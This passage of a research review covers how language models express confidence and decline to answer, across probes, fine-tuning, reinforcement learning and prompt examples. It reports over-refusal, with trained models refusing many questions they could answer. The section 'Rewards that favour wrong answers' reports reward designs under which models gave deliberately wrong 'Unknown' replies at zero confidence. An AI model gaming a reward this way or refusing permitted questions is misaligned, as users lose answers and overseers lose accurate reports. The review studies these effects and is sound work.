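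The models also handled these questions badly in practice. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of 120 false assumptions. When Wagner added an instruction to point out false assumptions, Llama challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false assumptions and 78% of the sound questions, so the instruction made it more critical but no better at telling the two apart. Using the probe to decide when to add the instruction worked better, with Llama challenging 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions.

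Some newer models challenge nonsense far more readily than older ones. Arena, a company that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench, a test that put 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics to more than 80 models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did much better than all others, and Arena concludes that the ability comes from specific training choices, not from size or reasoning. The Stack's *claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* is a news article about a benchmark of this kind. It reports that models from before the second half of 2025 accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time, while recent Claude models challenge more than 90% of them. But BullshitBench has no sound questions for comparison, so a high score may only mean that a model challenges everything.

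*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on two versions of multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. The models were allowed to abstain. With the right answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

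Some abstentions were probably justified even when the right answer was among the options, because a model may not know which option is right. But the abstention rate depended much more on the model than on whether the options included the right answer.

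## Can training make a model state its confidence accurately?

Developers can train a model to decline to answer more or less often. Making its stated confidence match how often it is right is harder, because nobody knows in advance how confident the model should be. Researchers have to work this out from the model's own successes and failures.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to state its confidence. They chose arithmetic, where a program can write the questions and check the answers. Their test, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, such as adding, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number below a given limit. Most tasks have several levels of difficulty, which depend on the number of digits and on how the numbers are written (1000 or 1,000). The problems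 that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so it couldn't succeed just by copying how people express doubt.

### Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own success rate

For the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3 only on tasks related to addition and subtraction. They sampled 100 questions at each level of each task, about 10,000 in all, and recorded GPT-3's answers. They then labelled every question with the share of answers GPT-3 got right at that level. For example, if GPT-3 was right 19% of the time when rounding five-digit numbers, all 100 answers had the label "Confidence: 19%", whether right or wrong.

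These labels are approximate, since 1000 + 1000 gets the same label as the much harder 4738 + 2965. The researchers therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when matching the labels more closely no longer improved the scores for individual answers. They kept GPT-3's original answers, so any improvement came from better confidence estimates and not from better arithmetic.

They then tested the model on two new kinds of question. The first kind has several right answers, as in "Name any prime number smaller than 100". The second involves multiplication or division and has one right answer. They compared four methods:

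- **Stated confidence:** the percentage that the fine-tuned model writes after the answer.
- **Answer probability:** the probability GPT-3 gives to its answer, adjusted for length, with no extra training.
- **True-or-false probability:** the probability of "True" from a GPT-3 fine-tuned to label its answers true or false.
- **Constant:** the same confidence for every answer, chosen to give the best score on the training questions.

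The table gives Brier scores and calibration errors, both multiplied by 100. Always saying 50% would earn a Brier score of 25.

| Method | Several answers: Brier | Several answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer probability | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
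| True-or-false probability | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best method for questions with several answers, but only slightly better than always saying 50%. The other three methods did worse than that, mainly because their estimates were far too low. Judging by the constant's scores, GPT-3 got about 26% of the training questions right, but 58% of the questions with several answers. The answer probability likely had a different problem, since GPT-3 could split it among many right answers.

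On multiplication and division, stated confidence was the worst of the four methods. Its calibration error was more than twice that of the constant baseline, which did well because GPT-3's accuracy on these questions (about 18%) was close to its accuracy in training. The two probability-based methods had much better Brier scores than stated confidence.

A later comparison in the paper gives different Brier scores for stated confidence, 29.0 on questions with several answers and 12.7 on multiplication and division. An appendix shows that these scores belong to a version that states its confidence with one of five words instead of a percentage. Lin and colleagues say that words and numbers perform similarly, but the choice changes the conclusions. The version with words beat the constant on multiplication and division, but on questions with several answers it did worse than always saying 50%.

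The choice of training questions also affects calibration. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead, the percentages it stated had a calibration error of 40.7 on questions with several answers. GPT-3 had answered so few of the training questions correctly that labels above 50% were rare, and the fine-tuned model seemed to write only percentages it had seen in training.

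### What GPT-3 learned

The model didn't simply learn to put the token probability of its answer into words, though it may have used that probability along with other information. Lin and colleagues argue this because stated confidence did much better than the answer probability on questions with several answers. On multiplication and division, the two methods' scores were only moderately correlated across question types.

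The model might instead have learned surface cues, such as that sums with longer numbers are harder. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear probe on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of each question and answer.

| Method | Several answers: Brier | Multiplication and division: Brier |
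|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Surface cues | 29.7 | 17.7 |
| Probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 14.0 |

A regression on surface cues did almost as well as GPT-3 stating its confidence in words on questions with several answers, but much worse on multiplication and division. The regression was fitted without any multiplication or division questions, so it had no information about how hard they were. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic, and could have learned that multiplication is usually harder than addition without knowing anything about itself. The comparison therefore shows that these cues don't fully explain GPT-3's performance, but general knowledge of what makes arithmetic hard still could.

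Lin and colleagues treat the probe as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had information related to correctness and learned to express it. Their finding that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning fits this explanation. But the probe used embeddings from another GPT-3 model, fine-tuned to compare meanings, and its score of 14.0 is only slightly better than the constant's 15.3.

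The labels also limit what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. All questions of one type had the same label, so the training taught GPT-3 which types it found hard, but not how to distinguish a sum it would get right from a similar one it would get wrong.

### Training models to say "I don't know"

Later studies labelled each question separately. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and checked the answers. They then fine-tuned it to give the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if its own answer had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

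They compared the new method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, using three LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion weights. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident in are right. On subjects left out of training, the new method did better in four of six comparisons. On one set of factual questions, it raised the largest model's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered the middle-sized model's from 78.1 to 74.6. Average precision also depends on how many answers are right, so these differences do not measure self-knowledge alone.

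Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Llama 2 7B to refuse outright when it did not know an answer. They sampled ten answers from the model to each TriviaQA question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. They then trained the model to give one of its right answers to known questions and a fixed refusal to the rest.

They also tried preference training (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. The favoured reply was a right answer for known questions and the refusal for unknown ones. Their main score is the share of all questions on which the model either gave a right answer or refused an unknown question. The last row of the table follows from the scoring method.

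| Method | Right answers, TriviaQA | Warranted refusals, TriviaQA | Total, TriviaQA | Total, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| Preference training | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Refusing every question | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning made the model refuse too much. Needless refusals made up 19.2% of all its replies on TriviaQA, meaning it refused about 43% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Preference training recovered most of the lost answers but also reduced the number of warranted refusals.

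The results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, are weaker than they look. Llama 2 did not know the answers to 75.4% of the questions, so refusing every question would have scored 75.4%, higher than the best method tested, which scored 72.3%. A model that refused every question would be useless, but the comparison shows that a higher total score can come from refusing more often.

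The same problem affects a test of whether the labels need to come from the model itself. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels from two other models, its total on TriviaQA fell from 74.8% to 69.0% and 61.9%. They concluded that each model needs its own labels, but the other models' labels also marked more questions as unknown, which taught Llama 2 to refuse more often. Needless refusals rose to 28% and 36% of all replies, so the experiment does not separate the effect of self-knowledge from the effect of refusing more often.

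Part of the problem may be questions that a model can only partly answer. The model may guess the right answer by luck, or it may know the answer but phrase it in a way that the checker marks wrong. Zhang and colleagues generally got better results when they sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions whose answers disagreed most as "unsure".

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained a probe to separate known questions from unknown ones, then fine-tuned the model only on the quarter of questions that the probe classified most clearly. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, trained on TriviaQA. The score combines F1 for answering known questions with F1 for declining unknown ones.

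| Test | Instruction in the prompt | Training with labels from one answer | Training on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 |

Removing unclear cases added about 3 to 5 points on Llama and at most 3 on Qwen3 8B. Ordinary training had a much less consistent effect. It helped greatly on TriviaQA and SciQ, but on Natural Questions it was no better than telling the model to decline when unsure.

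### How ordinary training damages calibration

Some overconfidence comes from earlier training. Kadavath and colleagues found that their pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but versions trained with human feedback seemed badly calibrated. Raising the softmax temperature to 2.5, which turns a 99% probability for one of two options into 86%, largely corrected their calibration on several tests. Changing the temperature adds no information about the question, so feedback training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme while preserving their information about the answer.

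OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report is another early source for this effect. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that reinforcement learning tends to leave models overconfident.

One cause of overconfidence may be the reward models that developers use to imitate human preferences. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which standard reward models gave higher scores to replies that expressed high confidence.

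Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess gets the same reward as "I don't know", and stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They first removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. On six other datasets, the model's accuracy barely changed after training, but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

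On HotpotQA itself, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% and the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have the same calibration error at 63% accuracy. Its AUROC would be 0.50, which is also what the researchers measured. The trained model's confidence therefore gave users almost no help in finding its mistakes.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on the stated confidence. Researchers then don't need to decide what confidence each answer deserves, because a proper scoring rule needs only the stated confidence q and whether the answer was right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a logarithmic rule:

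reward = ln q if the answer is right, and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong.

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a right answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.11 and a wrong one scores −2.30. At 50% confidence, both score −0.69. Kadavath and colleagues used this score, with its sign reversed, as the loss for training P(IK), so the model again does best by stating its true chance of being right.

Training improved Llama 3 8B's ratings of its confidence, which it gave on a scale from 0 to 10 after answering TriviaQA questions. The training rewarded only the rating, so answer accuracy stayed at 63%. The calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.82 for both agreement among repeated answers and a trained probe.

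Damani and colleagues wanted to improve answers and confidence together, so they added a reward for correctness to the Brier score. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)².

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

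The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore scores highest when it gives that answer and states its confidence accurately.

Training with this reward gave almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA as the ordinary reward (62.1% compared with 63.0%) but a much lower calibration error (0.03 compared with 0.37). The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement remained without this analysis, with a calibration error of 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only to 0.34.

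### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Small changes to the reward can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the Brier penalty counts twice. A model that states its true chance of being right then has an expected reward of

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it is the better choice for every question that the model has less than an even chance of answering.

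Tan and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA with some of the supporting text removed, using several rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20% | 2% |

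Accuracy fell almost to zero on a set of difficult maths problems with the last two rewards, and on every dataset when the researchers rewarded calibration alone. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but loses answers that might have been right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this problem by holding each answer fixed when they rewarded the confidence.

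Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that should not favour wrong answers, some of which penalised overconfidence more heavily and others underconfidence. The models' errors in confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction, and rewarding correctness alone generally left them the most overconfident. But one of the new rewards cut accuracy on the easier maths problems from 53% to 33%, so a reward with the right incentives in theory can still train a model badly.

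The choice of rule mattered much less in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), which trained a model to predict whether it would complete a multi-step task. On recorded attempts at online shopping tasks, six rewards with a confidence term gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while a reward without one gave 0.56. Because the attempts were already complete, the model could not improve its score by failing on purpose.

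Hathidara also trained the model on live household tasks in a text-based simulator, where its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the model could predict which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, so it had mostly learned which tasks were hard for it.

### Rewarding refusals

Models can also earn rewards for declining unanswerable questions. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on examples of refusals that explain what is missing. They then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Apart from a point for using the right format, the rewards were:

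| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while needless refusals rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%. Without the penalty for needless refusals, the model refused 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones.

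When Liang and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from training, accuracy rose to 67.5%, but the model refused only 4.4% of unanswerable questions, fewer than before any training. This is evidence that training only on solvable problems can teach a model to answer even unanswerable questions. It is more direct than the evidence in *AbstentionBench*, which compares finished reasoning models.

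However, the reward does not teach a model to admit gaps in its own knowledge. If a question has an answer, a guess earns at least 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. A model that is sure a question is answerable therefore earns more by guessing, even if it has no idea of the answer.

### Does learned confidence transfer to new subjects?

Training usually makes a model's stated confidence more accurate on new subjects, but the improvement is smaller than on the subjects it was trained on. Two of the studies that used scoring rules as rewards show this most clearly. The first three rows of the table come from Bani-Harouni and colleagues and the rest from Damani and colleagues.

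| Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| TriviaQA | Medical exams | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | Common sense | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
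| Maths | Five other datasets | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

The AUROC rose on every new group of questions, so the models learned something that applies beyond their training data. After training on HotpotQA, Qwen ranked its answers almost as well on the six other datasets as on HotpotQA itself. The AUROC was lower on medicine and common sense (about 0.65) than on trivia (0.86), but this gap is harder to interpret because mistakes on those two subjects may be harder to predict even for a model trained on them.

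Calibration transferred less well. After training on HotpotQA, the calibration error was seven times as large on other datasets as on HotpotQA. When the model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%. Calibration also transferred poorly for P(IK) and for GPT-3 in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, where GPT-3's stated confidence was too low on questions easier than those in training. A user could therefore use learned confidence to decide which answers to check first, but answers given with 80% confidence on a new subject may not be right 80% of the time.

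Training to refuse also transfers unevenly. Abstain-R1 gained 59 percentage points on a test drawn largely from the same datasets as its training examples. On Abstain-QA, which was not used in its training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by only 10 points, from 30.0% to 40.1%, and needless refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

More elaborate training can improve calibration but reduce accuracy. Before one of their maths experiments, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty written by another model. This gave the lowest calibration error on other subjects, 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra step. All the reinforcement-learning experiments on stated confidence used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, so they provide little evidence about how well such training would transfer in the largest current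 models.

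## How much do examples in the prompt help?

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, which users of commercial chatbots do not have, but anyone can put examples in a prompt. Researchers have tried examples that show only questions and answers, examples that add a confidence to each answer, and records of which questions the model itself got right. The examples often changed how confident or cautious a model was overall, but did much less to help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

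### Questions with answers

Yin and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT models the SelfAware questions, about a third of which have no known answer, alone, with instructions, and with solved examples. Instructions and examples both raised F1 scores, and larger models' advantage was clearest when the prompt contained examples.

The researchers report that adding examples to the prompt improved the score of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, by 27.96% over the bare question. This could mean percentage points or a relative gain. If davinci started at 40%, for example, it would reach 68% if the figure means percentage points, but only 51% if it means a relative gain. The difference matters because a model that always replied "unknown" would score about 47%.

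Examples also brought davinci much closer to the later davinci models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Examples in the prompt can therefore give some of the same improvement as instruction tuning, at least on a test of recognising unanswerable questions.

Kadavath and colleagues found that, on questions that do have answers, examples mainly improved calibration. Five examples from the same BIG-Bench task made their models' probabilities more accurate. But the models were still reluctant to choose "none of the above", and examples did not help much when the researchers asked for P(IK) in words.

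For P(True), 20 examples from the same test improved calibration but improved AUROC only a little. One likely reason is that random examples from a test show how often answers to it are right, which helps a model set its overall level of confidence but not decide which answers to doubt. The fixed prompt of six examples can't show this success rate, because it always has three true answers and three false ones.

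On GSM8K and HumanEval, the six fixed examples even seemed better than the 20 at picking out right answers, which is surprising because none of the six was a maths word problem or a program. The 20 examples still gave better Brier scores.

### When a few examples make calibration worse

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave Meta's LLaMA models up to eight examples per question. They drew new examples for each question, ran every experiment ten times, and used the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. The table gives accuracy and calibration error for the version with 30 billion weights on four of the eight tasks.

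| Task | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 37%, 0.26 | 83%, 0.04 | 82%, 0.05 | 86%, 0.05 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 61%, 0.08 | 93%, 0.16 | 96%, 0.11 | 96%, 0.08 |
| Common sense (Commonsense QA) | 36%, 0.05 | 59%, 0.23 | 64%, 0.28 | 65%, 0.29 |
| Basic science (OpenBook QA) | 39%, 0.04 | 56%, 0.23 | 65%, 0.21 | 66%, 0.19 |

A single example raised accuracy on all eight tasks but increased the calibration error on six of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration worsens at first and then improves as more examples are added. The film reviews fit this pattern well, but on the other five tasks where one example increased the error, the error was still well above its starting level with the largest number of examples they tried.

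The low calibration errors without examples are less impressive than they look, because always giving a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would produce even lower ones. Most users would prefer the model that gets 65% right, even if its calibration is worse.

Poor calibration sometimes meant underconfidence. With one example in the prompt, the model judged 93% of the film reviews correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of its calibration error of 0.16, and at least 0.09 must come from underconfidence. On the reasoning tasks, where the examples included written explanations, the model was overconfident. As the number of examples grew, it gave high confidence to a larger share of its wrong answers.

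### Adding a confidence to each example

As an alternative to fine-tuning GPT-3 in their arithmetic experiments, Lin and colleagues put between 1 and 50 of their training examples in the prompt. They labelled each one with GPT-3's success rate on similar questions, which gave the model information about its own accuracy that correct answers written by other people don't contain. One example was the question 877 + 47, with the answer 924 and the label "Confidence: 59%". The prompt ended with a new question, GPT-3's answer to it and the word "Confidence:", and the model had to fill in the rest.

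The researchers drew a new random set of examples for every test question. With a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the last example, so the results depended heavily on which example that was.

They also used a method called expected-value decoding. Instead of taking the percentage GPT-3 was most likely to write, they averaged the five likeliest, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose GPT-3 gives "40%" a probability of 0.5, "60%" a probability of 0.3 and "80%" a probability of 0.2. An ordinary reply would be 40%, but the expected value is

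0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 54%.

With only a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was badly calibrated on both kinds of new question, those with several right answers and those on multiplication and division. Its calibration began to improve at about 25 examples, and with 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model.

This comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because the researchers used expected values for the prompted model and ordinary replies for the fine-tuned one. Using expected values for the fine-tuned model improved its Brier score only from 0.220 to 0.215 on questions with several answers. But Lin and colleagues note that the choice matters more when there are few examples, and a user would see only the likeliest percentage. Labelling the 50 examples also meant marking many more than 50 answers, since each percentage came from about 100.

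### Three examples on newer models

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models three examples in the prompt. Before each model answered a question, they asked it how likely it was to answer correctly. They scored these estimates on "capability calibration", which compares the model's confidence with its chance of answering the question correctly, rather than with whether one particular answer was right.

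Let qᵢ be the model's stated confidence on question i, and pᵢ the share of its sampled answers that are right, which the researchers estimated from 100 samples. For N questions, the score is

(1/N) Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²,

and lower is better. The target pᵢ is the same quantity that P(IK) predicts, and the score is the expected Brier score without its p(1 − p) term, which the stated confidence cannot change.

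The examples came from the training questions of the dataset used for the test. The table also gives the score of a probe on the model's activations.

| Model | TriviaQA: no examples | TriviaQA: 3 examples | TriviaQA: probe | GSM8K: no examples | GSM8K: 3 examples | GSM8K: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.110 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.116 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
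| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.103 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

Three examples made the scores slightly worse on TriviaQA for all three models and slightly better on GSM8K. Most of the changes are so small that different examples might have reversed them.

Even with examples in the prompt, Olmo and Qwen scored worse than they would have by stating the same confidence every time. On TriviaQA, always saying 50% would have scored about 0.19 for Olmo and 0.20 for Qwen, better than either model did with or without examples. On GSM8K, each model gets more than 93% of the answers right. If Olmo and Qwen had always given their average accuracy as their confidence, both would have scored 0.041, slightly better than they did with three examples. Only gpt-oss-20b did better than a constant confidence on both datasets.

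The probe did better than the examples in five of the six comparisons, all except gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K. But the researchers trained it on about 7,500 questions from each dataset, so the comparison is uneven. The probe was also less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. When Yang and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and tested it on TriviaQA, it scored between 0.22 and 0.29, roughly as badly as Olmo's and Qwen's stated confidence.

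### Learning from past failures

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether language models become more careful about taking on a kind of task after repeatedly failing at it, as people often do. The study used programming tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families.

The researchers first measured the models' confidence without showing them any record of past results. Each model read 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. They turned off step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at estimating their chances than weaker ones. More capable Claude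 models were less overconfident and ranked the tasks better, as measured by AUROC, but most of them still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

In the next experiment, the model acted as a contractor and received nine offers of work, one after another. It earned $1 for solving a task, lost $1 for failing, and could decline. Before each decision, it estimated its chance of success. All the earlier offers stayed in the prompt, along with any code the model had submitted and whether that code had worked.

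Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could. They used each of the 512 possible nine-task sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so the next task always had a 50% chance of being solvable, regardless of the tasks before it.

If a model accepts a share T of the tasks it can solve and a share F of those it cannot, its expected profit per offer is

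0.5 × T − 0.5 × F dollars.

A model with perfect judgement would earn $0.50. A model that accepts everything (T = F = 1) earns nothing on average. If it instead accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others, it earns $0.20. It can achieve this just by requiring more confidence before it accepts, without ranking the tasks any better.

The models that became more profitable did so mainly by declining more work. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits had risen even though its AUROC had not. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly for the same reason. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Several smaller models became worse at ranking the tasks.

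No model lost its overconfidence. Even at the ninth offer, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%.

Claude Sonnet 3.5's stated confidence fell much less than the number of contracts it accepted. Barkan and colleagues explain this by estimating, for each model, the lowest confidence at which it would accept a contract. These thresholds predicted nearly all of the models' decisions. A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any task with a better than even chance of success, but the models required a higher chance, which economists call risk aversion. Their decisions were therefore sensible given their confidence estimates, but those estimates were too high. If a model accepts only above 80% and most of its estimates are between 80% and 90%, lowering every estimate by ten points will make it decline most of the work, although it is still far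 too confident.

The prompt said that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that the models should be more judicious in future. The experiment had no version without this strong hint, so we can't know how much the models would have learned from failure alone. It is also a weak test of self-knowledge in the narrow sense. All the original models could solve the same tasks, so a model could have made excellent choices by judging how hard each task was in general.

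### Confidence during a long task

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing problems in real software. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Its context included everything it had done so far on the task, but no record of success or failure on other tasks.

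All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first step.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so their rankings improved at first. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

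### Replaying a scored game

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a longer record, with a score for every confidence they had stated. The model first plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with four options each. If it gives an answer with confidence q, its score is

30 × log₂(4q) if the answer is right, and 30 × log₂(4(1 − q)/3) if it is wrong.

At 25% confidence, the level of a pure guess, the model scores 0 whether its answer is right or wrong. At 90%, it gains 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. This scoring is a version of the logarithmic rule, so the best strategy is to state the true chance of being right.

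The researchers then put a record of the whole game before every test question. For each round, the record gives the model's answer and confidence, the right answer, the score, and a running verdict such as "overconfident". The prompt also tells the model to think step by step.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20b and OpenAI's o3-mini, using TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). They also tested each part of the prompt alone. The table gives averages over all the models and datasets.

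| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The full method reduced the calibration error by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130, but step-by-step reasoning alone accounted for four fifths of that reduction. Much of the effect of reasoning came from increasing the number of correct answers. Without reasoning, Llama solved only 13% of the GSM8K problems, with an average confidence of roughly 96%. With reasoning it solved 85%, so similarly high confidence would have been much closer to its actual accuracy.

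Fang and colleagues also report that their method had a lower average calibration error than three other prompting methods and a method that votes among samples. But the best of those four had an error of 0.218, so step-by-step reasoning without the game would also have beaten them all.

The game record itself reduced the calibration error by 0.03 to 0.04, with or without reasoning. It slightly raised the AUROC, a measure of discrimination, when the model answered directly, but slightly lowered it when the model reasoned first.

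The exact scoring rule seems to have mattered little. In another version of the game, a right answer earned q − 1/4 and a wrong one lost the same amount. This rule isn't strictly proper, although Fang and colleagues describe it that way. As with a penalty based on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model trying to maximise its score would state the highest confidence allowed whenever it had a better than even chance of being right. Yet the average calibration error was only 0.011 higher than with the logarithmic rule. The models were probably responding to the visible record of their mistakes rather than to the scoring incentives.

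### When examples are most likely to help

More examples are not always better. In Lin and colleagues' study, GPT-3 needed at least 25 to improve, but Fang and colleagues found that 10 rounds of their game worked about as well as 50. On GSM8K, Llama's calibration error was 0.077 after 10 rounds and 0.106 after 50. On MMLU-Pro, extending the game from 50 rounds to 100 raised Llama's error from 0.329 to 0.382. Lin and colleagues' examples had to teach GPT-3 different success rates for many kinds of arithmetic, whereas a few rounds of the game are enough to show that a model is generally overconfident.

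Varied examples also help. When Zhang and colleagues gave the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights eight different film reviews as examples, it reached 95% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.06. When they repeated a single example instead, accuracy fell to 82% and calibration error rose to 0.11 with one way of repeating it, and the figures were 61% and 0.22 with another.

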